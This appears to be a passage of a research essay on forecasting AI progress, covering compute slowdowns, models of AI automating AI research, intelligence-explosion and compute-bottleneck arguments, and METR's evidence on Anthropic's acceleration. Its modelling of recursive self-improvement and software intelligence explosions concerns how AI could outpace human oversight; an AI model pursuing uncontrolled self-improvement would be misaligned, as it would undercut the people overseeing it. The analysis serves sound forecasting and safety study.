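| Compute slows around 2030 | 510 hours | 32 work-years | 640 work-years | August 2028 | November 2032 |
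| Both slowdowns | 210 hours | 1.7 work-years | 9 work-years | April 2030 | after 2035 |

The values for 2035 differ by a factor of almost 500,000, but in every row AI reaches a one-work-year horizon within the same 20-month window. The choice of variant therefore matters less than the 2035 column suggests for a catastrophe model with a threshold near one work-year. With a threshold of 100 work-years, the danger arrives in 2030 or no earlier than 2036, depending on the variant.

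Flat spending after 2030 is a severe assumption. According to You and Bye, mature technology giants have recently grown 20% to 30% a year. If compute spending grew 30% a year from 2031, the compute-slowdown variant would reach about 4,500 work-years in 2035 instead of 640.

These horizons are for benchmarks, and a slower curve lengthens the delay before AI reaches the same horizon on real work. For an 18-fold gap between the two, the delay is 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, as calculated earlier, and 29 months if it doubles every seven.

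### The case for a plateau

People who expect growth to fade think the past few years' growth relied on industrial capacity that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI with the web, which spread fast because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. When ChatGPT appeared, the semiconductor industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and was used to surges in demand. AI companies could buy from that industry without waiting for a new one to be built. Once they have used up the existing capacity, their growth depends on how fast people can build factories and power plants.

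*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong comment, predicts that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029 to 2031, when each company would be spending about $100 billion a year on compute. After that, the compute for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, would grow little faster than chip performance per dollar. Slower compute growth also means fewer experiments, so efficiency gains slow too. If each doubling of effective compute then adds less capability than the one before, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data hints, the curve could become nearly level even without a fundamental barrier to AI progress.

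The usual reply is that people have predicted slowdowns before and growth has continued. One example is the logistic fit described earlier, which put the turning point in June 2025. Revenue is another. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026, even though You and Bye describe it as natural to have expected growth to settle as the companies got larger. Chip growth did slow after 2023, but progress on Epoch's index sped up at the same time.

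That record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a plateau next year. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because developers got past the chip slowdown partly by increasing their share of the world's compute and reinforcement learning's share of training, and neither share can exceed 100%. But slower compute growth alone doesn't produce a plateau. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since flat spending still adds chips for years, the chips improve, and researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute. In the table's slowest row, the horizon still grows more than fivefold between 2030 and 2035. A plateau would also require sharply diminishing returns, and the evidence for those is thin because it comes from only two families of 2024 models.

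The supply of compute for the next two years is also largely settled. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so many of those that will open in 2028 are already planned or under construction. A plateau before then would have to come from weaker returns to compute, not a shortage of it.

### Common errors

Modellers should not report the ceiling of a fitted logistic curve as a finding, because data from the early part of the curve barely constrain it. Suppose an exponential trend has reached 40 hours. A logistic curve with the same early growth would be at 39.6 hours if its ceiling were 4,000 hours, 36.4 if it were 400, and 28.6 if it were 100. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so a measurement that uncertain cannot distinguish the curves. The fitting program will still return a ceiling, often with a narrow interval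 around it, because the modeller has assumed that one exists. Modellers should base the ceiling on an argument about inputs or the task, and try several values.

Another error is to slow the growth of training compute while leaving algorithmic efficiency on its old trend. A chip shortage would normally slow the growth of both training and experimental compute. With λ/β at 0.95, halving the growth of training compute alone cuts horizon growth by about a quarter, while halving the growth of both cuts it by half.

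Modellers also confuse three growth rates: 2.5-fold a year for new chips sold worldwide, about fourfold for a leading developer's total compute and fivefold for the largest training runs. Using the chip growth rate for training runs makes the slowdown start several years too early. Using the training-run rate until 2035 assumes that a single run can keep taking a growing share of its developer's chips, and that the developer can keep acquiring a growing share of the world's.

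## Drawing the accelerated curve

Past measurements are of little use for estimating how much AI will speed up AI research, because most of that help is still to come. A modeller therefore has to add a model of the feedback to draw an accelerated path. Thomas Kwa published the simplest such model in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

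### A feedback loop in two equations

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

S is algorithmic efficiency and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. L is human research labour and f is the automation fraction. The first two factors, (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, make up research output. The exponents α and ζ set how much output rises with labour and with compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

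In the second equation, σ is the logistic function and E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The parameter v is the speed of automation. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50% to 73%.

Better algorithms raise effective compute, which raises f and with it the labour multiplier, 1/(1 − f). Research output rises and algorithms improve further.

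| Quantity | Kwa's range or path | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | 5-fold |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.86 (v = 0.35) |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.28 (α = 0.25, ζ = 0.65) |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| Growth of L | doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year | the same |
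| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029; 2-fold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 | the same, with 2-fold in 2029 |

Kwa describes the values as "basically educated guesses". His simulations draw each one at random from its range, with values near the middle more likely.

### One year by hand

S and C start at 1 in January 2026. If efficiency grows fivefold during the year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, and multiplying it by v gives 0.90. Adding this to the initial log-odds of f raises them from −0.51 (f = 37.5%) to 0.39 (f = 60%).

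The labour multiplier has risen from 1.6 to 2.5, and there are twice as many researchers, so effective labour is 3.1 times as large. That raises research output by a factor of 3.1^0.25, or 1.33. The extra compute raises it by a factor of 2.6^0.65, or 1.86. Together they make output about 2.5 times as large.

But improvements are now harder to find. Raising efficiency by 1% takes 2.8 times (5^0.65) as much output as it did a year earlier. Efficiency growth therefore slows to 87% of its old rate, from fivefold a year to fourfold. With half-year steps, which let the slowdown start during the year, growth falls only to 4.4-fold. The table continues that calculation.

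| January | f | Labour multiplier | Effect of that multiplier on research output | Growth of efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1.6 | 1.12× | 5.0-fold |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4 | 1.25× | 4.4-fold |
| 2029 | 89% | 8.8 | 1.72× | 4.4-fold |
| 2031 | 97% | 30 | 2.35× | 2.9-fold |
| 2033 | 99% | 97 | 3.14× | 2.7-fold |

This run reaches 99% automation in early 2033. Kwa's median is the middle or end of 2032 (he gives both). In most of his simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its present level and algorithms are 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient.

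Most of that growth comes from compute rather than feedback. In the worked run, research output grows about 200-fold by January 2033. Compute contributes a factor of 38, hiring 1.9 and further automation only 2.8. If the labour multiplier had stayed at 1.6 throughout, AI would have reached the same effective compute about ten months later. At these settings, the model behaves much like steady scaling with a modest boost.

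The loop also can't accelerate by itself. As f approaches 1, each doubling of efficiency raises research output by a factor of 2^(v × α) through automation, but makes further improvements 2^β times as hard to find. Acceleration requires v × α to exceed β. The highest v and α in Kwa's ranges give a product of 0.23, which is below his lowest β of 0.3.

Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never does all of the research, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another, and AI never gets better than people at choosing experiments. His results are best read as a forecast of what happens if automation continues without any of the more dramatic feedback.

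The date of 99% automation depends mainly on β and v. Setting β to 0.9 moves it to 2034. Slow automation alone delays it until 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, meaning effective compute must grow at least 37-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### From labour to progress

The values in the fourth column of the table are much smaller than those in the third because labour has a small exponent. With α at 0.25, five times the labour gives 5^0.25, or about 1.5, times the research output. To get five times the output from labour alone, a developer needs 5⁴, or 625, times the labour. In the simple model, AI would have to do 99.84% of the tasks to provide that much.

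The exponent is small both because of the need for experiments and because adding people helps less than making each person faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, the gain from parallel coders is roughly the square root of their number, so 100 times as many coders get about as much done as the original team working ten times faster.

The exponent α is uncertain, and the conversion is very sensitive to it. Five times the output requires about 100 times the labour at α = 0.35, and nearly 10 million times at α = 0.1.

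The effect on the capability curve is smaller still, because higher research output speeds up only algorithmic progress. In Kwa's starting conditions, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute for the other 37%. If research output rises 1.5-fold, effective compute grows about 1.3 times as fast (0.37 + 0.63 × 1.5). A time horizon that doubled every four months would then double about every three months, if each doubling of effective compute still adds the same number of horizon doublings.

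Even this speed-up is temporary if the labour multiplier stops rising. With β at 0.65, a permanent fivefold increase in labour eventually leaves efficiency only 1.9 times as high as it would otherwise have been, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. At fivefold growth a year, that gain equals less than five months of progress. If AI has made a laboratory's engineers five times as productive, a modeller should therefore not multiply the slope of the capability curve by five, or even by 1.3 for the rest of the decade.

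### Coding, taste and self-improvement

The AI Futures Project's model allows stronger feedback because it treats research taste as a separate skill. Taste affects how much a project learns from each experiment, so better taste can raise output even if the number of experiments is fixed.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff using at most 5% of the project's compute. The limit excludes systems that would need an impractical amount of compute to do the work. To estimate when this stage ends, the model extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% success against effective compute, instead of calendar time, until they reach the length at which the forecasters think AI could replace the staff.

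In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's and AI can automate the research entirely. This stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when it finishes learning to code. It goes slowly if the project is short of compute for experiments, because faster coding then mostly produces experiments that have to wait for compute.

The third stage is self-improvement after people are no longer needed. Better coding helps less and less, and the pace depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency makes research taste 2^m times as productive and improvements 2^β times as hard to find, progress speeds up when m is larger than β, even without extra compute or better coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

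The project expresses the result as b, the time that one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In December 2025 its median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. Each doubling of efficiency makes taste about 19% more productive and further improvements about 24% harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes about 5% longer. Doubling the research speed-up takes about four doublings of efficiency, over which these 5% increases compound to about 20%, so b = 1.2.

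If the first doubling of the speed-up takes six months, the next two take 7.2 and 8.7 months. At b = 0.7, they would take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and under the formula the speed-up would become infinite after 20 months unless physical limits stopped it first. Doublings got faster in 38% of the project's simulations, and b was below 0.7 in 17%.

The median case is close to the boundary. Raising m from 0.248 to 0.32 would be enough to make progress speed up. In the other direction, the project describes its estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find as fairly aggressive, and its β is near the bottom of Kwa's range. If β were 0.65, the midpoint of that range, b would be about 3, and self-improvement through taste would soon fade.

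Capability can still rise quickly when b is above 1, because the full model also includes growing compute and some continued gains from coding. Simulations range from a takeoff lasting a few months to one that stalls until the project gets more chips.

Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion uses a different measure of whether feedback overcomes diminishing returns. It extends *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argued from empirical evidence that feedback could do so. The measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also supplies more research input, so if r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

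As the AI Futures Project explains, Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from the falling cost of achieving a fixed level of performance, and convert improvements in AI into numbers of parallel workers. The project considers research taste a more natural unit. Its own median values give an r of 0.79 (0.248/0.315). The takeoff model it published with *AI 2027* used 1.56 and 2.77, which give a b between 0.64 and 0.78. The project switched from accelerating to slowing doublings mostly because it changed how it estimates AI's improvement at research, not because it observed a slowdown in AI.

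### Whether fixed computing power stops the loop

A software intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving while the number of chips stays the same. Sceptics object that research would run short of chips for experiments. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function:

Y = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and N is cognitive labour, all relative to today. The weight of compute is w, and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour can't raise Y above w^(1/ρ) while compute stays at today's level. At ρ = 0 the function becomes the product of powers in Kwa's model, which has no ceiling.

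Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets w at 0.5. The next table gives the pace of progress at that weight for three amounts of labour. The last column gives the ceiling at a compute weight of 0.75, which is closer to Kwa's assumptions.

| ρ | 5× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
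| 0 | 2.2× | 32× | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.1× | 10× | 32× | 4.2× |
| −0.4 | 2.0× | 4.9× | 5.7× | 2.1× |
| −1 | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2× | 1.3× |

With five times the labour, ρ hardly matters. With 1,000 times, it changes the pace by a factor of 16.

Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing, where ρ is about −0.4, to argue that a strong bottleneck would stall a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold in the manufacturing data, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median respondent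 guessed that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold.

More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and these get bigger as efficiency improves. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an absolute bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because estimates of algorithmic progress are so imprecise that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

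The last column of the table suggests that w matters at least as much as ρ, though Forethought treats it as less important. At ρ = −0.2, raising w from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the ceiling from 32 times today's pace to about four times. Davidson's ρ and Kwa's small share for labour together therefore imply a fairly low ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires only that the returns to research outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill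 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

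The results differ because computing got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold but the largest models need 100 times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. If companies then spend a growing share of their budget on compute, the price per calculation suggests that they are replacing people with cheap compute, while the cost per experiment suggests that they are paying more for something they can't do without.

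Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption also holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Even without a hard ceiling, compute can prevent an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a model with ρ = 0 in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research output. Its growth figures give an r of about 0.96 when labour and compute increase together. In a software-only explosion only labour increases, so the effective r falls to a third of that, about 0.32. The post proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams, which would provide much better evidence than data on past spending.

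*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks besides experiments: human labour for tasks AI can't do, computing power to run the AI researchers, and training compute and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more kinds of research. If research tasks are complements, a million cheap copies of an AI are of little use while people still have to do an essential step. The paper's model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to judge whether a shortage of it would prevent an intelligence explosion.

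Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The AI Futures Project's 38% is for a different event, because it includes every simulation in which taste alone makes doublings faster, even slightly.

For a capability curve, setting an explicit ceiling on the progress multiplier is safer than relying on a single value of ρ. Ceilings of 3, 10 and 30 cover most of the disagreement. A modeller who wants no ceiling should be able to explain how the AI would learn what works without running more experiments.

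### Superexponential time horizons

Some modellers also assume that time horizons would grow superexponentially even if AI contributed nothing to research. The AI Futures Project argues that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

The argument depends on what a horizon means. The project has in mind the task length beyond which an employer is better off hiring a person. METR's horizon depends only on the AI's success rate. People also fail more often at long tasks, so an AI could be better than any person at every length and still have a finite horizon by METR's definition.

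The endpoint also doesn't determine the path. The trend could bend gradually from now on, or stay exponential for years and then jump when AI acquires some missing skill. The project acknowledges both possibilities.

The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, with a first doubling of four months.

| Each doubling takes | AI reaches 100 work-years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
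| 5% longer than the last | February 2032 | never |
| the same time | October 2030 | never |
| 5% less time | October 2029 | May 2033 |
| 10% less time | February 2029 | January 2030 |

The date in the last column doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The time until that date is the length of the first doubling divided by the percentage reduction, so a horizon that starts at one second would reach infinity on the same day as one that starts at 40 hours.

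Kwa found that changing this parameter alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's model. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter, so he left them out of his own model. The project also expects compute to grow more slowly in the 2030s, which delays a late arrival further.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, tried a plain exponential with his other settings unchanged. This delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. The measured doubling time can therefore offset most of the effect of the unmeasured bend in the curve, which is a good reason to vary the two together.

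Recent horizons are too uncertain to determine how sharply the curve bends. Using the values given earlier, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5 and every 3.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the doubling time fell by about 6%. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it should have fallen by about 27%. The smaller fall seems to count against a strong bend, but METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about 2 to 8 hours. If GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours, the doubling time fell by 40%, and if it was 8 hours, the doubling time more than doubled.

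Kokotajlo was also reluctant to treat the speed-up after 2024 as a sign of the bend. Other benchmarks that nobody expects to be superexponential sped up too, and the growth of reinforcement learning could plausibly have caused all of these speed-ups.

A modeller who includes the bend has to avoid counting feedback twice. A trend that accelerates in calendar time may already include AI's help with research, and adding a progress multiplier would then count that help again. The AI Futures Project avoids this in principle by measuring the bend against effective compute and modelling research automation separately.

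### What is measured and what is guessed

| Quantity | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | chip sales, spending and published training runs | measured up to now, assumed for the 2030s |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | the part of progress that compute doesn't explain | measured with a very wide interval |
| f today | staff surveys, trials and records of AI use | partly observable, but still a guess in Kwa's model |
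| v, the speed of automation | would need repeated studies of the same work | guess |
| α, ζ, w and ρ | company spending, other industries, researchers' opinions | conflicting estimates |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | past efficiency gains compared with research inputs | rough estimate |
| m, how fast taste improves | how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures | indirect estimate |
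| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | forecasters' judgement | guess |
| Change in the length of each doubling | the argument about infinite horizons | guess |

The starting level and present slope of an accelerated curve therefore have some basis in data, but the amount of later acceleration is almost entirely judgement. Running thousands of simulations doesn't change this, because if a modeller draws m and β from guessed ranges, the share of runs that accelerate reflects those ranges.

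The choice of model can matter as much as the parameters. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, its forecast date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. New parameter estimates accounted for about one of those years, and a smaller effect from early automation accounted for two. Slower growth in compute and staff added another year, as did including compute for experiments, which the old model had left out.

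Better data on f, the automation fraction, would help most in the near term. Measuring f on the same kinds of work every six months would give its level, and comparing its rise with the growth of effective compute would give v. For example, if f rises from 40% to 60% while effective compute grows tenfold, the log-odds rise by 0.81 and v is 0.81/ln 10, or 0.35. No comparable method exists yet for β or m, which determine whether the curve keeps bending upward after AI has taken over most of the work.

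## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

An accelerated path needs a starting value for the progress multiplier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work inside the company, provides the most detailed evidence for it. The assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The public can check only part of that finding, and evidence from outside Anthropic points to a smaller effect.

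### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge for the investigation.

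The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumed spread of task difficulty. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

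The estimate also depends on which companies are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The trend also shifts a lot when a few new models are added, so it deserves the same caution as METR's horizon series. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

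METR's overall judgment rests on more than AECI. Most of the team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They had initially thought a clear acceleration was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so something in the internal data changed their minds.

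### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative. TheZvi quotes METR as saying the full version was about 100 pages long. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a modeller would need to set the parameters of a feedback loop.

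Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". It would be more useful to modellers if it included yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency, even rounded ones.

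Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want outside checks. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR told readers the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

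A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says more cautiously that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it.

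The central estimate barely supports Cotra. The comparison has to be with the fastest earlier rate, but METR itself suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the measured doubling is a recovery from that slow period.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls the number very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

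METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That leaves other inputs, such as compute for experiments, data and staff. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In the simple research model described earlier, where labour has an exponent of about 0.25, doubling the staff raises research output by only 19%, and it takes 16 times as many people to double output through hiring alone. Hiring could matter more than the model suggests if the new people are unusually good or the true exponent is higher.

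Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. This is a reasonable argument against a single breakthrough as the explanation, but a weaker one against hiring and spending, because a company can keep increasing both.

METR lists several reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong.

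- It could be too high if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, if AECI exaggerates progress because its tasks are easy to check, or if Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow.
- It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if further automation is adding more speed, or if AECI understates the models' practical effects, as it sometimes has.

Neither 1.9 nor 2 is a progress multiplier, because METR compares Anthropic's present with its past. A progress multiplier compares the present with what would be happening now without AI. To convert one into the other, let R be the current rate divided by the old one, and s the share of the increase that comes from AI:

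progress multiplier = R / (R − s × (R − 1))

If R is 1.9 and s is 80%, AI adds 0.72 times the old rate of progress. Without AI, progress would run at 1.18 times the old rate, so the multiplier is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

| Current rate compared with the old one | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4× (all developers' models) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
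| 1.9× | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3× | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The conversion assumes that AI contributed almost nothing in the earlier period. If AI was already helping a little in 2025, the true multipliers are slightly higher.

### The public frontier

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than the 14 to 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2024. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere, the best public scores should be rising much faster than before.

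Both results can be right. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year while the frontier gained 15, and Anthropic then sped up to 19. Its rate would have risen 1.9-fold, mostly by catching up, while the frontier's rate would hardly have changed. The public index also leaves out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. Without them, the data also fit the single jump mentioned earlier, which would have come with Anthropic's Mythos models.

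AI could be contributing to AI research even if growth is steady. In the worked run of the research model, algorithmic progress slowed slightly even as automation rose, because improvements got harder to find. The public trend might similarly have slowed without AI's help.

Faster growth doesn't prove that AI caused it, either. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter called Popst notes that Epoch's index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suspects a temporary boost from scaling up new methods, like the one described earlier for reinforcement learning. A comment is weak evidence, but the order of events makes it hard to attribute all acceleration since 2024 to AI speeding up AI research.

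According to Naam's analysis, OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' own tasks also rose more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted. The multipliers in the table are therefore best read as applying to progress on checkable tasks.

### Trials of AI's help

A randomised trial can separate AI's effect from hiring and other changes. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

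The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because the tools have improved so much. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to update the estimate, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up.

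Refusals like these bias the result downwards. Suppose half of all developers work 1.1 times as fast with AI and the other half three times as fast. If the faster half refuses to work without AI, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.1 even though the average is about 2. Time had also become hard to measure, because a developer who supervises several AI agents at once has no obvious way to divide an hour among the tasks.

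METR's next study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model to a new purpose. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

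This gain is from one model to the next, and doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a pilot with a single task, whose clear goal and score suit AI well. Even if all research labour became 1.8 times as productive, an exponent of 0.25 would turn that into only 16% more research output. But repeating the test with each new model would show whether AI's help keeps growing, which matters most for an accelerated path.

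The Decoder points out that METR's comparison of AI and human spending, described earlier, measures what AI can do by itself and gives very little evidence about how much AI speeds up human researchers. For example, a model that finds no good ideas can still save a researcher days of coding.

### Why self-reports mislead

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than any trial has found. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that for Mythos 5.

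METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with emoji reactions and little thought, and a few very high answers can pull up the average. If eight people vote for 3-fold and two vote for 48-fold, the average is 12-fold. In its review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. The errors can be large, as in the 2025 trial, where developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

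Even an accurate answer could be misleading. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Someone who sets up 12 experiments in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at setting up experiments, but if the other 11 weren't worth doing before, the value of the work has risen much less. The experiments also still can't run until chips are available.

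People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work instead of its speed. In an AI usage survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains. METR also found tentative signs in people's public output that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

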